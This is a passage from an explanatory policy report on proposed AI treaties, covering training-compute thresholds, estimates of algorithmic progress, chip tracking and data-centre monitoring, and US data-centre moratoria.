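| 10²¹ | Miotti | Developers and users must show that they have safeguards | BERT (3 × 10²⁰) | GPT-2 (2 × 10²¹) |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | GPT-2 (2 × 10²¹) | Llama 2 7B (8 × 10²²) |
| 10²³, post-training only | Scher and colleagues | Prohibited | Most fine-tuning by small firms | Probably the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 |
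| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | New training prohibited | Llama 2 70B (8 × 10²³) | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti | Training, possession and use prohibited | Llama 2 70B (8 × 10²³) | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁵ (reported) | American bill | Paused until the new department has rules | Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10²⁴) | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | Prohibited | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | None known by the end of 2025 |

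The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are third-party estimates, since OpenAI and xAI haven't published their own. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ operations because they expect models trained with less than that to be safe if developers use the methods of mid-2025, and because it leaves some room for those methods to improve. They cite as one precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty shows that rival governments can agree on a numerical limit, but training compute is a less direct measure of the damage a model can do than yield is for a bomb.

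The lower limit is 10²² FLOP because a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident, since sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach it, and because models trained with that much computation have seemed harmless so far. Anyone planning a larger run would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP required. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began, and officials could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

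The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of their developers have published the weights, so governments could not stop people from using these models, but they could stop anyone from improving them with another large training run. The limit applies to each run, so an agreement would also need a rule for adding up the computation used in several runs on the same model.

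Miotti's treaty would ban possessing or using models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as training them. In 2023 this would have meant switching off GPT-4. The treaty treats both of its thresholds as imperfect proxies and would require governments to review them at least once a year.

The compute limit matters less in the American bill, because its clause on precursors applies to any system with a forbidden ability, no matter how much compute the developer used. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute the advanced models the bill covers.

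Aguirre's limit would have let companies keep training at about the scale they had reached when he published it, but not at ten times that scale. He wants to rule out systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy while keeping powerful tools that lack one of the three. He would also cap the speed of any running system at 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do.

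### How better methods wear a threshold down

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time until developers need only a tenth as much is

t = ln 10 / ln r.

At r = 3, a tenfold gain takes about 2.1 years. At r = 6 it takes 1.3 years, and at r = 60 it takes less than seven months. The formula can also convert the difference between two proposed limits into years. Aguirre's limit is a thousand times the one Scher and colleagues chose, a difference of three tenfold gains. At r = 3, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

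Published estimates of r vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, based on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts r at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. In the Epoch AI newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

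The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, he found that r was between 16 and 60 for models released since 2023. After considering other evidence, he expected r to be about 20 for the following year, which would mean a tenfold gain about every nine months. He had published the treaty, which used a figure of 3, a month earlier. He now thought he should have known that 3 was too low, because the study behind it covered only the first stage of training.

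| Yearly factor | Source | Tenfold gain | GPT-4's level with 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-4's level with 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 2.1 years | 2.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 | Scher's highest result | 0.6 years | 0.7 years | 1.9 years |

The last two columns count from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and assume that training it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later, was a better model and used about a sixth of the compute. If the two models were equally good, r would be about 3, so the true figure for this pair is higher because DeepSeek-V3 was better. The estimate of 60 looks too high here, because it implies that an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could have matched GPT-4's abilities by early 2025.

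Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Officials could respond to steady improvement by lowering the threshold on a schedule, but an invention like this might leave them no time to adjust it.

If governments lowered the limit to keep pace, they would also have to reduce the draft treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s. After about two and a half years at r = 3, one H100 could do the work that originally took 16.

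### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that researchers measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that all fall between a factor of 3 and 4 a year. Their agreement means less than it appears to, because one comes from the 2024 study of training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of running models.

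Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers can match an ability that somebody has already reached. For each of several levels on an index of benchmark scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines gave a factor of 60.

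But some of these lines rested on only two models, and the results for individual levels ran from 2 to nearly 30,000. A critic in the comments argued that such scattered results made the method unreliable, and pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ between September 2025 and September 2026. If that was right, developers could match a model that the draft treaty would prohibit only a year later, while staying well within the treaty's limit.

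Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is how much a model gains from additional compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and then calculated how fast b had risen among the leading models. The average value of k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly factor was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

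The weak point is k, which could be estimated from only three families of Llama models, with four models in each. A small error in k makes a large difference to r. The estimate of k was 0.20 for Llama 2, which implies a yearly factor of 4, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which implies a factor of 20. If compute helps less than people think, better methods must account for more of the observed progress.

Better data may also explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Ho points out in the newsletter that a factor of 10 a year would mean methods became a million times as efficient in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. But developers now filter their data carefully and add text written by other models. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities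 of the model it imitated and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

Finally, the gains from better algorithms may depend on how much compute developers use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend gives a factor of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this extrapolation covers a 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the trend holds, most of the measured progress came from using a few inventions, including the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data, at ever larger scales.

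### What would happen to progress under a ban

All of these estimates cover a period in which researchers worked freely and had more chips and more colleagues every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of roughly 140% a year in the headcount of AI laboratories since ChatGPT appeared. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research on algorithms, but a limit on training would probably slow researchers' progress even without that restriction. Many methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers could no longer run the large tests needed to find out which.

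Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that the effect could be large. Of the 6,930-fold efficiency gain they can account for between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. If nobody could train above 10²⁴ FLOP and only scale-independent gains continued, efficiency would improve by about 9% a year and a tenfold gain would take around 26 years. This estimate is too optimistic to rely on, since the experiments left out post-training and did not test better data. Researchers might also find methods that suit the permitted scale. Still, the estimate gives reason to doubt that the compute needed would keep falling by a factor of 3 or more.

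Catch-up also threatens a ban less than Scher's figures suggest. Distillation helps a small model approach the best existing one but does little to help it go further. If governments imposed a limit before anyone had built a dangerous system, developers using less compute would mostly be catching up with models that the treaty already lets people use. Scher's high estimates would matter much more if governments waited until a dangerous system existed, because others might then be able to copy it with little compute within a year or two.

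A cap on training compute would remove a good part of AI progress even if research were unrestricted. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If better methods also make training three times as efficient each year, the combined effect equals a fifteenfold increase in compute, which a cap would reduce to threefold. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the cap would remove about 60% of the yearly improvement. If methods make training ten times as efficient each year, the cap would remove only about 40%.

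### Compute as a proxy for danger

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models often outperform larger, older ones. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B, released the following year, gave answers that people generally preferred but took only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a limit of 10²⁴ would have allowed it while prohibiting Falcon 180B.

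Defenders of compute limits accept that compute is a rough guide. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer it to tests of dangerous abilities because testers can look only for the dangers they have thought of. Officials can measure compute objectively, and they can act before the model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered measures that include memory and the connections between chips, but thought these too complicated to use as the trigger for a pause.

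In a 2024 paper, AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a more modest case for thresholds. They think regulators should use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and that it should not determine by itself what a developer has to do. The European Union uses its threshold in roughly this way. If a harmless model exceeds this kind of threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a ban would stop the model from being built. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports the draft treaty's 10²² threshold much better than its 10²⁴ one.

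The case for using compute in a ban depends on how bad it would be to permit a dangerous model. If a model just above the line might end civilisation, it makes sense to forbid many harmless models to stop it. Someone who thinks the danger is small or distant will find the same rule absurd. To prove the draft treaty's limit too high, an opponent would have to show that someone could build a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using current methods. Hooker's examples don't show this, though they do show that compute is a poor way to rank models from different years.

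### Improving a model after training

A developer can also make a model more capable without a large training run. According to estimates Epoch AI collected, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute. Individual improvements in post-training usually raised performance as much as increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 30.

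In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters that it had trained on about 800,000 worked examples produced with R1. The model solved 70% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, one training pass over them all would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹), or about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is about a thirtieth of the post-training limit in the draft treaty, and a run of that size would not need approval.

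Scher and colleagues could reply that R1 was the source of the new ability, and that DeepSeek could not have trained R1 under their rules. The post-training step from V3 to R1 probably took several times 10²³ FLOP. But anyone can now download R1. The limit would make it harder to produce a better teacher model than today's, but it would do little to stop people from copying the abilities of existing models.

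Longer inference is harder to control. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a 10,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A user can request a thousand answers and keep the best for roughly the price of one very long conversation. A company that produced a billion such answers would use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none of that computation would count as training unless the company used the answers to adjust a model.

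Aguirre's cap on running speed addresses this directly, though at 10²⁰ operations a second it would affect only the largest systems. Scher and colleagues place no general limit on inference with existing models. They acknowledge that reasoning models may be an early sign that training compute is becoming less important. They think that if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, governments would have to control inference too, which would be far more intrusive.

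### Adjusting the limit and making exceptions

Officials can lower a threshold if better methods make it too high. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing new models on a broad range of tasks. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model needed, an expert panel would lower the threshold. The European Commission can already change the threshold in the AI Act without a full vote in Parliament.

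Methods could improve by a factor of 3 or 6 between Miotti's yearly reviews, so the limit would need at least that much of a safety margin. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. Methods that improve 60-fold in a year improve by only about 40% in 30 days, so this emergency power is fast enough for anything except a sudden breakthrough. But either the United States or China could refuse to extend the change beyond the 30 days.

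Lowering the limit would affect only new training under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, but under Miotti's treaty it would also make more existing models illegal to possess. If governments lowered Miotti's limit to 10²³ FLOP, anyone with a copy of Llama 2 70B, a chatbot from 2023, would have to delete it.

A lower threshold also covers more harmless models, including the largest protein and DNA models. The draft treaty allows exemptions for them. The technical body could let a medical or self-driving project train above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or approve such projects by default between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Its head would decide which activities were safe enough, and the United States and China could each veto the decision.

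This works well for a model that can only steer a car or read a scan. It works less well for a medical assistant that a company builds on a general language model, because a model that can discuss a patient's symptoms can usually write software too. To decide whether to exempt the assistant, officials would have to judge what the finished model could do, but Scher and colleagues chose a compute limit because nobody can reliably predict that. Officials would have to make more of these judgements each time they lowered the threshold.

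## Finding and monitoring the chips

A limit on training can work only if inspectors know where the chips are and what people are doing with them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would monitor the factories that make AI chips, register each new chip, find the chips already sold, gather them in declared data centres and check how their owners use them. Governments could begin most of this with existing methods. Checking how chips are used is the hardest step technically, and researchers are still working out how to do it.

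### The factories

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It produces the logic die, the part that does the calculating, from other companies' designs. By Epoch AI's count, chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic die, and a packaging plant joins the memory to the die.

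Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, guessed that about three factories make all the logic dies. He called this speculative, but inspectors could watch every exit even if there were ten. They could also compare counts from different stages of production. An H100 uses five stacks of memory. If memory makers had shipped five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plants reported only 900,000 finished chips, inspectors would ask about the other 500,000 stacks. Some would be defective, so the counts would never match exactly. Packaging and memory are good places to count because they were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

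Governments now control this supply chain mostly through export restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of each further measure. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant work, and "low" that nobody has even a working prototype. Watching for new factory construction gets a high rating, and inspecting existing factories gets a medium one. The ratings cover only the technology, so a measure can get a high rating even if no government would accept it.

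Inspectors would also need access to China's own factories, because Huawei's Ascend chips give China a second, though still much smaller, source of supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Taiwan is a diplomatic problem because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement, which includes the United States, that already lets international nuclear inspectors visit Taiwan.

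Phone buyers would hardly notice inspectors at TSMC, because AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The treaty's export rules would affect more people who have nothing to do with AI than any other part of the scheme. Members would need authorisation to sell advanced non-AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and the draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre or newer process. Manufacturers have made such chips since about 2011 for products including cars, televisions and Wi-Fi routers. A country that refused to join could therefore lose access to much of modern electronics. This may be deliberate, since the drafters want membership to be attractive.

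Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan to end the production of AI chips. Rival countries could check this easily, because owners cannot hide a chip factory and a closed one uses little electricity. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, so the existing stock would shrink without confiscation. But hospitals and laboratories would also be unable to replace their chips.

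### Registering new chips

The draft treaty would track each AI chip from the factory to its installation in a declared data centre. Owners of large clusters would give their governments the location, type and serial numbers of their chips, and governments would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission.

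Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar global registry, along with identity checks on buyers like those banks do. Tracking shipments needs no new technology, because manufacturers and distributors already keep sales records, but nobody has combined those records into an international registry. Epoch AI's researchers piece together the best public count from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Their *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's capacity to "Other" customers and leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China.

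A register records where a chip is supposed to be, and engineers have designed ways for the chip to confirm this. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within four milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 600 kilometres away. In December 2025 Nvidia announced location software that customers could choose to install. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls for a tamper-resistant mechanism that is always on and stops a chip from working if it cannot confirm its location. Barnett and colleagues gave this kind of hardware a low readiness rating in 2025.

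For most lawful owners, the burden would be paperwork and delay. A university that lends a server to a neighbouring department would have to plan two weeks ahead.

### The limit of 16 chips

The treaty applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes, so inspectors do not have to find every AI chip. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to one another or work together on a job. The limit is meant to leave hobbyists alone while making a prohibited training run impractically slow.

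At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, sixteen H100s perform

16 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At this rate they reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins, in about 18 days. They reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years, by which time many of the chips would have worn out. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50% utilisation. Two years is a long time to run an illegal project, but short enough to matter if the ban lasts for decades.

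Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but many institutions do. A standard server holds eight, so a laboratory with two servers is exactly at the limit, and a third would put it over. Several universities would have to accept monitoring. Stanford has a cluster of 248 H100s, Princeton bought 300, and the University of Texas at Austin announced 600 in 2024. Monitoring would also be required for Recursion, an American drug discovery company with 504, and Gefion, Denmark's national AI supercomputer, which has 1,528.

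The limit also allows fewer machines as chips improve. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips have about as much computing power as 18 H100s, so a research group could exceed the limit by buying one server. Eight of AMD's MI300X chips have the power of fewer than 11 H100s, but their 1,536 gigabytes of memory also exceeds what is allowed. Scher described a limit of eight H100s in his talk, and the published draft says the limit may have to return to that level.

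### Finding the chips already sold

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, and about 16 million of these were probably running, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024, the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If total sales grew at the same rate, they would reach the equivalent of roughly 50 million H100s by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of two million H100s.

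Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the treaty uses their 16-bit speed, so a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic counts for half as much in Epoch AI's figures as it would under the treaty.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they had 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. Inspectors could therefore account for most of the world's AI computing by visiting the data centres of a few companies.

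But even a small share of untracked chips matters. One percent of the chips running at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 160,000 H100s, which together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours. Barnett argues that a ban's success depends on the absolute number of untracked chips rather than their proportion. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher than some others, though the ranges overlap.

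Appendix D of the MIRI report describes a search that begins with the largest clusters. The times in this table are based on 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed.

| H100s in a cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline | Useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
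| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, payments to owners |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 | Payments to owners, sting operations |
| 1 | 10 months | 80 years | None | None |

The largest sites are easy to find because of their electricity use. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. A cluster of 10,000 therefore needs about 14 megawatts and a substation that satellites can photograph. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. Small clusters are harder to detect this way, since sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, less than a roadside fast charger for electric cars.

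For smaller clusters, investigators would follow sales records and talk to the technicians who install servers and cooling equipment. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, including broken ones that someone might repair. Scher is much less sure about finding small data centres than large ones. He hopes that most owners will obey a law requiring them to report their chips, since most clusters of this size belong to companies. That hope is reasonable for a university or a drug company, but a reporting law gives one government little reason to believe that another has reported all its chips.

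The schedule also conflicts with the treaty. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility, while the appendix allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A cluster of slightly under 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run in a month, but governments would not have to find it until day 100. The damage from one such run would probably be small, because the resulting model would be no more capable than some that people can already download.

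### Moving chips to monitored sites

Large data centres could stay where they are, with their present owners, once inspectors had installed cameras and seals. Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100s would generally have to move them to a larger site and use them over the internet. Stanford, Princeton and Recursion would all have to move theirs. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, since companies that rent computing from a cloud provider already work this way.

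Most research can use computers at a distant site, because a biologist can analyse a protein from anywhere. That would not work for a machine that has to be next to an instrument. LHCb, one of the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, has used several hundred graphics cards to decide which collisions to keep as data arrive from the detector. These cards amount to at least twice the 16-chip limit, but nobody could send that much data to a distant site in time. Inspectors would have to treat the experiment as a declared facility, and each such exception would add a place for them to visit.

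Building facilities to hold all these chips would also take time and money. The treaty calls for governments to keep the number of sites small enough to monitor, and a site might have to be within 12 hours of an international airport. In the United States, the government could take property for this purpose but would have to pay for it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the chips are in declared buildings, inspectors have to separate permitted work from forbidden training, which they could do by limiting the connections between chips. In a large training run, groups of chips process different parts of the data and then exchange the updates they have calculated for the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, each group sends about 140 gigabytes at every step. This would take about 45 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits a second, and a long run has hundreds of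 thousands of steps. An answer to a user's question is only a few kilobytes, so inference could continue almost normally.

The same restriction would also stop much scientific computing. Climate models and fluid simulations exchange data between chips at every step, because each part of the simulation affects the parts next to it. For these machines, the treaty would let officials restrict numerical precision instead, since the simulations use 64-bit numbers and AI training uses lower precision. Enforcing this reliably on existing chips would be difficult.

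Inspectors could also ask the owner for a list of completed jobs and repeat some of them elsewhere. If 5% of the listed jobs were false, repeating 60 chosen at random would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This would not take many chips, but inspectors would need the owner's code, data and weights, which companies guard closely. They would also need other evidence, such as power readings, to show that the list was complete.

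The most precise checks would be built into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe designs for chips that stop after a set number of operations unless they receive a new licence, or that work only with a fixed group of other chips. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, though they hope engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years.

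Barnett and colleagues give a high rating to data-centre controls, including limits on connections and switches to turn off chips. This seems generous. In his talk a month later, Scher called checking chip use "early stage research" and said that nobody was sure how to do it. The equipment for limiting connections exists, but researchers have not shown that such limits would stop a government that owned the chips and was determined to cheat.

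If inspectors could not verify what a data centre was doing, the treaty would require its owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power. But if many data centres were shut down this way, people would lose the chatbots and research tools that the treaty is supposed to let them keep.

### Why monitoring may have to cover inference

Barnett and colleagues distinguish three capacities a government may need: restricting training, post-training and inference. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips, so monitoring large clusters is enough to prevent one.

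The 16-chip limit does much less to prevent post-training. Sixteen H100s could reach the treaty's separate post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about six months, and could repeat DeepSeek's training of Llama on examples from R1 in about six days. Modern post-training is also harder to distinguish from inference, because a model often spends much of the run producing answers for the training software to score.

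Restricting inference is harder still. Barnett estimates that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore run almost any existing model if its owner had the weights.

This matters only if an existing model is dangerous to run. Suppose a company trained one that could help to design a pathogen or take over AI research. Governments could order the company to delete it, but the company could not prove that it had. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run, and someone might have stolen a copy. To be sure that nobody was using the model, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster able to run it. They would either examine what people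 ask their computers to do, looking for forbidden work, or check that each machine ran only approved models.

Lowering the limit to eight H100s would not solve this. Eight H100s have a combined 640 gigabytes of memory, and developers can often store a model's weights in half the usual space with little loss of quality, so a one-terabyte model would still fit once compressed. The limit would have to fall to a handful of chips, and every small firm or hospital department with an AI server would need inspections. If the model could do AI research, its owner could also use it to find better training methods without starting a large training run.

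In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a concern. METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress makes that less certain. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, and some of Anthropic's internal models may be close to meeting this definition. If they meet it, he thinks governments should at least monitor inference at the company that made them. Because Anthropic has not released those models' weights, it might be enough to monitor the company and its cloud providers. If the weights were public, governments would have to monitor inference elsewhere too.

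### Home computers and released weights

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. The card's list price was about $2,000. The estimate relies on benchmark scores, which tend to overstate how capable small models are, so the delay is probably longer for practical work. Some people have run much larger models at home. Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory in 2025, and owners soon ran a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on it.

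No current proposal counts consumer computers reliably. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its estimate of the world's stock of chips. Under the draft treaty, a person could own up to 40 RTX 5090s without exceeding the memory limit. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of any monitoring, but say this might be impossible if dangerous models had spread or become very cheap to train. They give the technology for monitoring home computers a low rating.

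A halt on large training runs would probably lengthen the delay before frontier abilities reached home computers. The models that fit on a gaming card are small, but training them takes a great deal of computation. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, has about 33 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would forbid another run of that size. People could still improve existing small models with post-training, which takes less computation, so progress on home computers would slow rather than stop.

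Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If a developer has shared them with only a few partners, authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, though Barnett doubts that authorities could verify this. Researchers have proposed models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can train further, but Barnett and colleagues give both ideas a low rating. A government that wants to be able to restrict a model's weights later therefore has to act before release. It can do that today, because a rule against publishing certain weights requires no new technology.

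The burden would fall on people who use open models to save money or because they cannot send private data to an outside company. Barnett also recommends that governments limit how many AI chips small buyers can purchase and encourage them to rent computing instead. This would keep the chips where inspectors can find them, but universities would depend more on a few large companies for their research.

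### Training across many sites

The 16-chip limit is based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large cluster. Researchers at AI companies and in smaller groups have been developing ways to train one model across many sites, partly because a single site may not have enough power. The treaty's definition would already cover this, since chips that work together on a job count as one cluster wherever they are. But enforcement would be harder, because inspectors would have to find a network of small sites instead of one large building.

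Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. The estimate also put their growth in compute at about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. This forecast is weak because it rests on a small number of projects and because each increase in scale requires many more participants with expensive chips.

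The treaty's limit is also far below the frontier, so training over the internet could reach it sooner. Covenant-72B, a model that volunteers trained this way and released in 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That implies roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, nearly half of what the treaty would allow. The volunteers worked and recruited in public, and nobody knows whether a secret group could assemble as many chips.

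## Stopping the construction of data centres

No government monitors AI chips as closely as the draft treaty would require, but several have stopped companies from building data centres to house them. A data centre moratorium temporarily halts new construction, and it is the only kind of halt on advanced computing that has become binding in parts of the United States. New York stopped issuing some of the permits that large data centres need, Texas stopped connecting them to its main grid, and dozens of towns voted for limits in November 2026. Most supporters of these measures wanted to keep electricity bills down and protect water supplies and neighbourhoods, and many of them do not oppose AI.

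### How a moratorium works

A company that wants to build a large data centre usually needs three approvals. The town or county has to allow the land use. The state has to issue environmental permits, for example for generator exhaust and for rainwater running off the construction site. The grid operator has to agree to supply the electricity, after studying whether its power lines and power stations can handle the load. Withholding any one of these approvals can stop a project, so officials don't have to inspect chips or find out how they would be used.

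This method's weakness is that it doesn't restrict existing data centres. More than 130 were already operating in New York when the governor paused permits, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), and they kept operating. Their owners can also install better chips. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.3 times as much work as an H100 and draws about 1.4 times the power, so replacing H100s with B200s would provide roughly 60% more computing from the same electricity supply.

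A moratorium can slow the growth of AI computing, but it does not stop companies from training models on the chips they already have. A company with 100,000 H100s could still reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. The company might also gain from the moratorium. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites early market commentary that working data centres are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition.

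### New York and Texas

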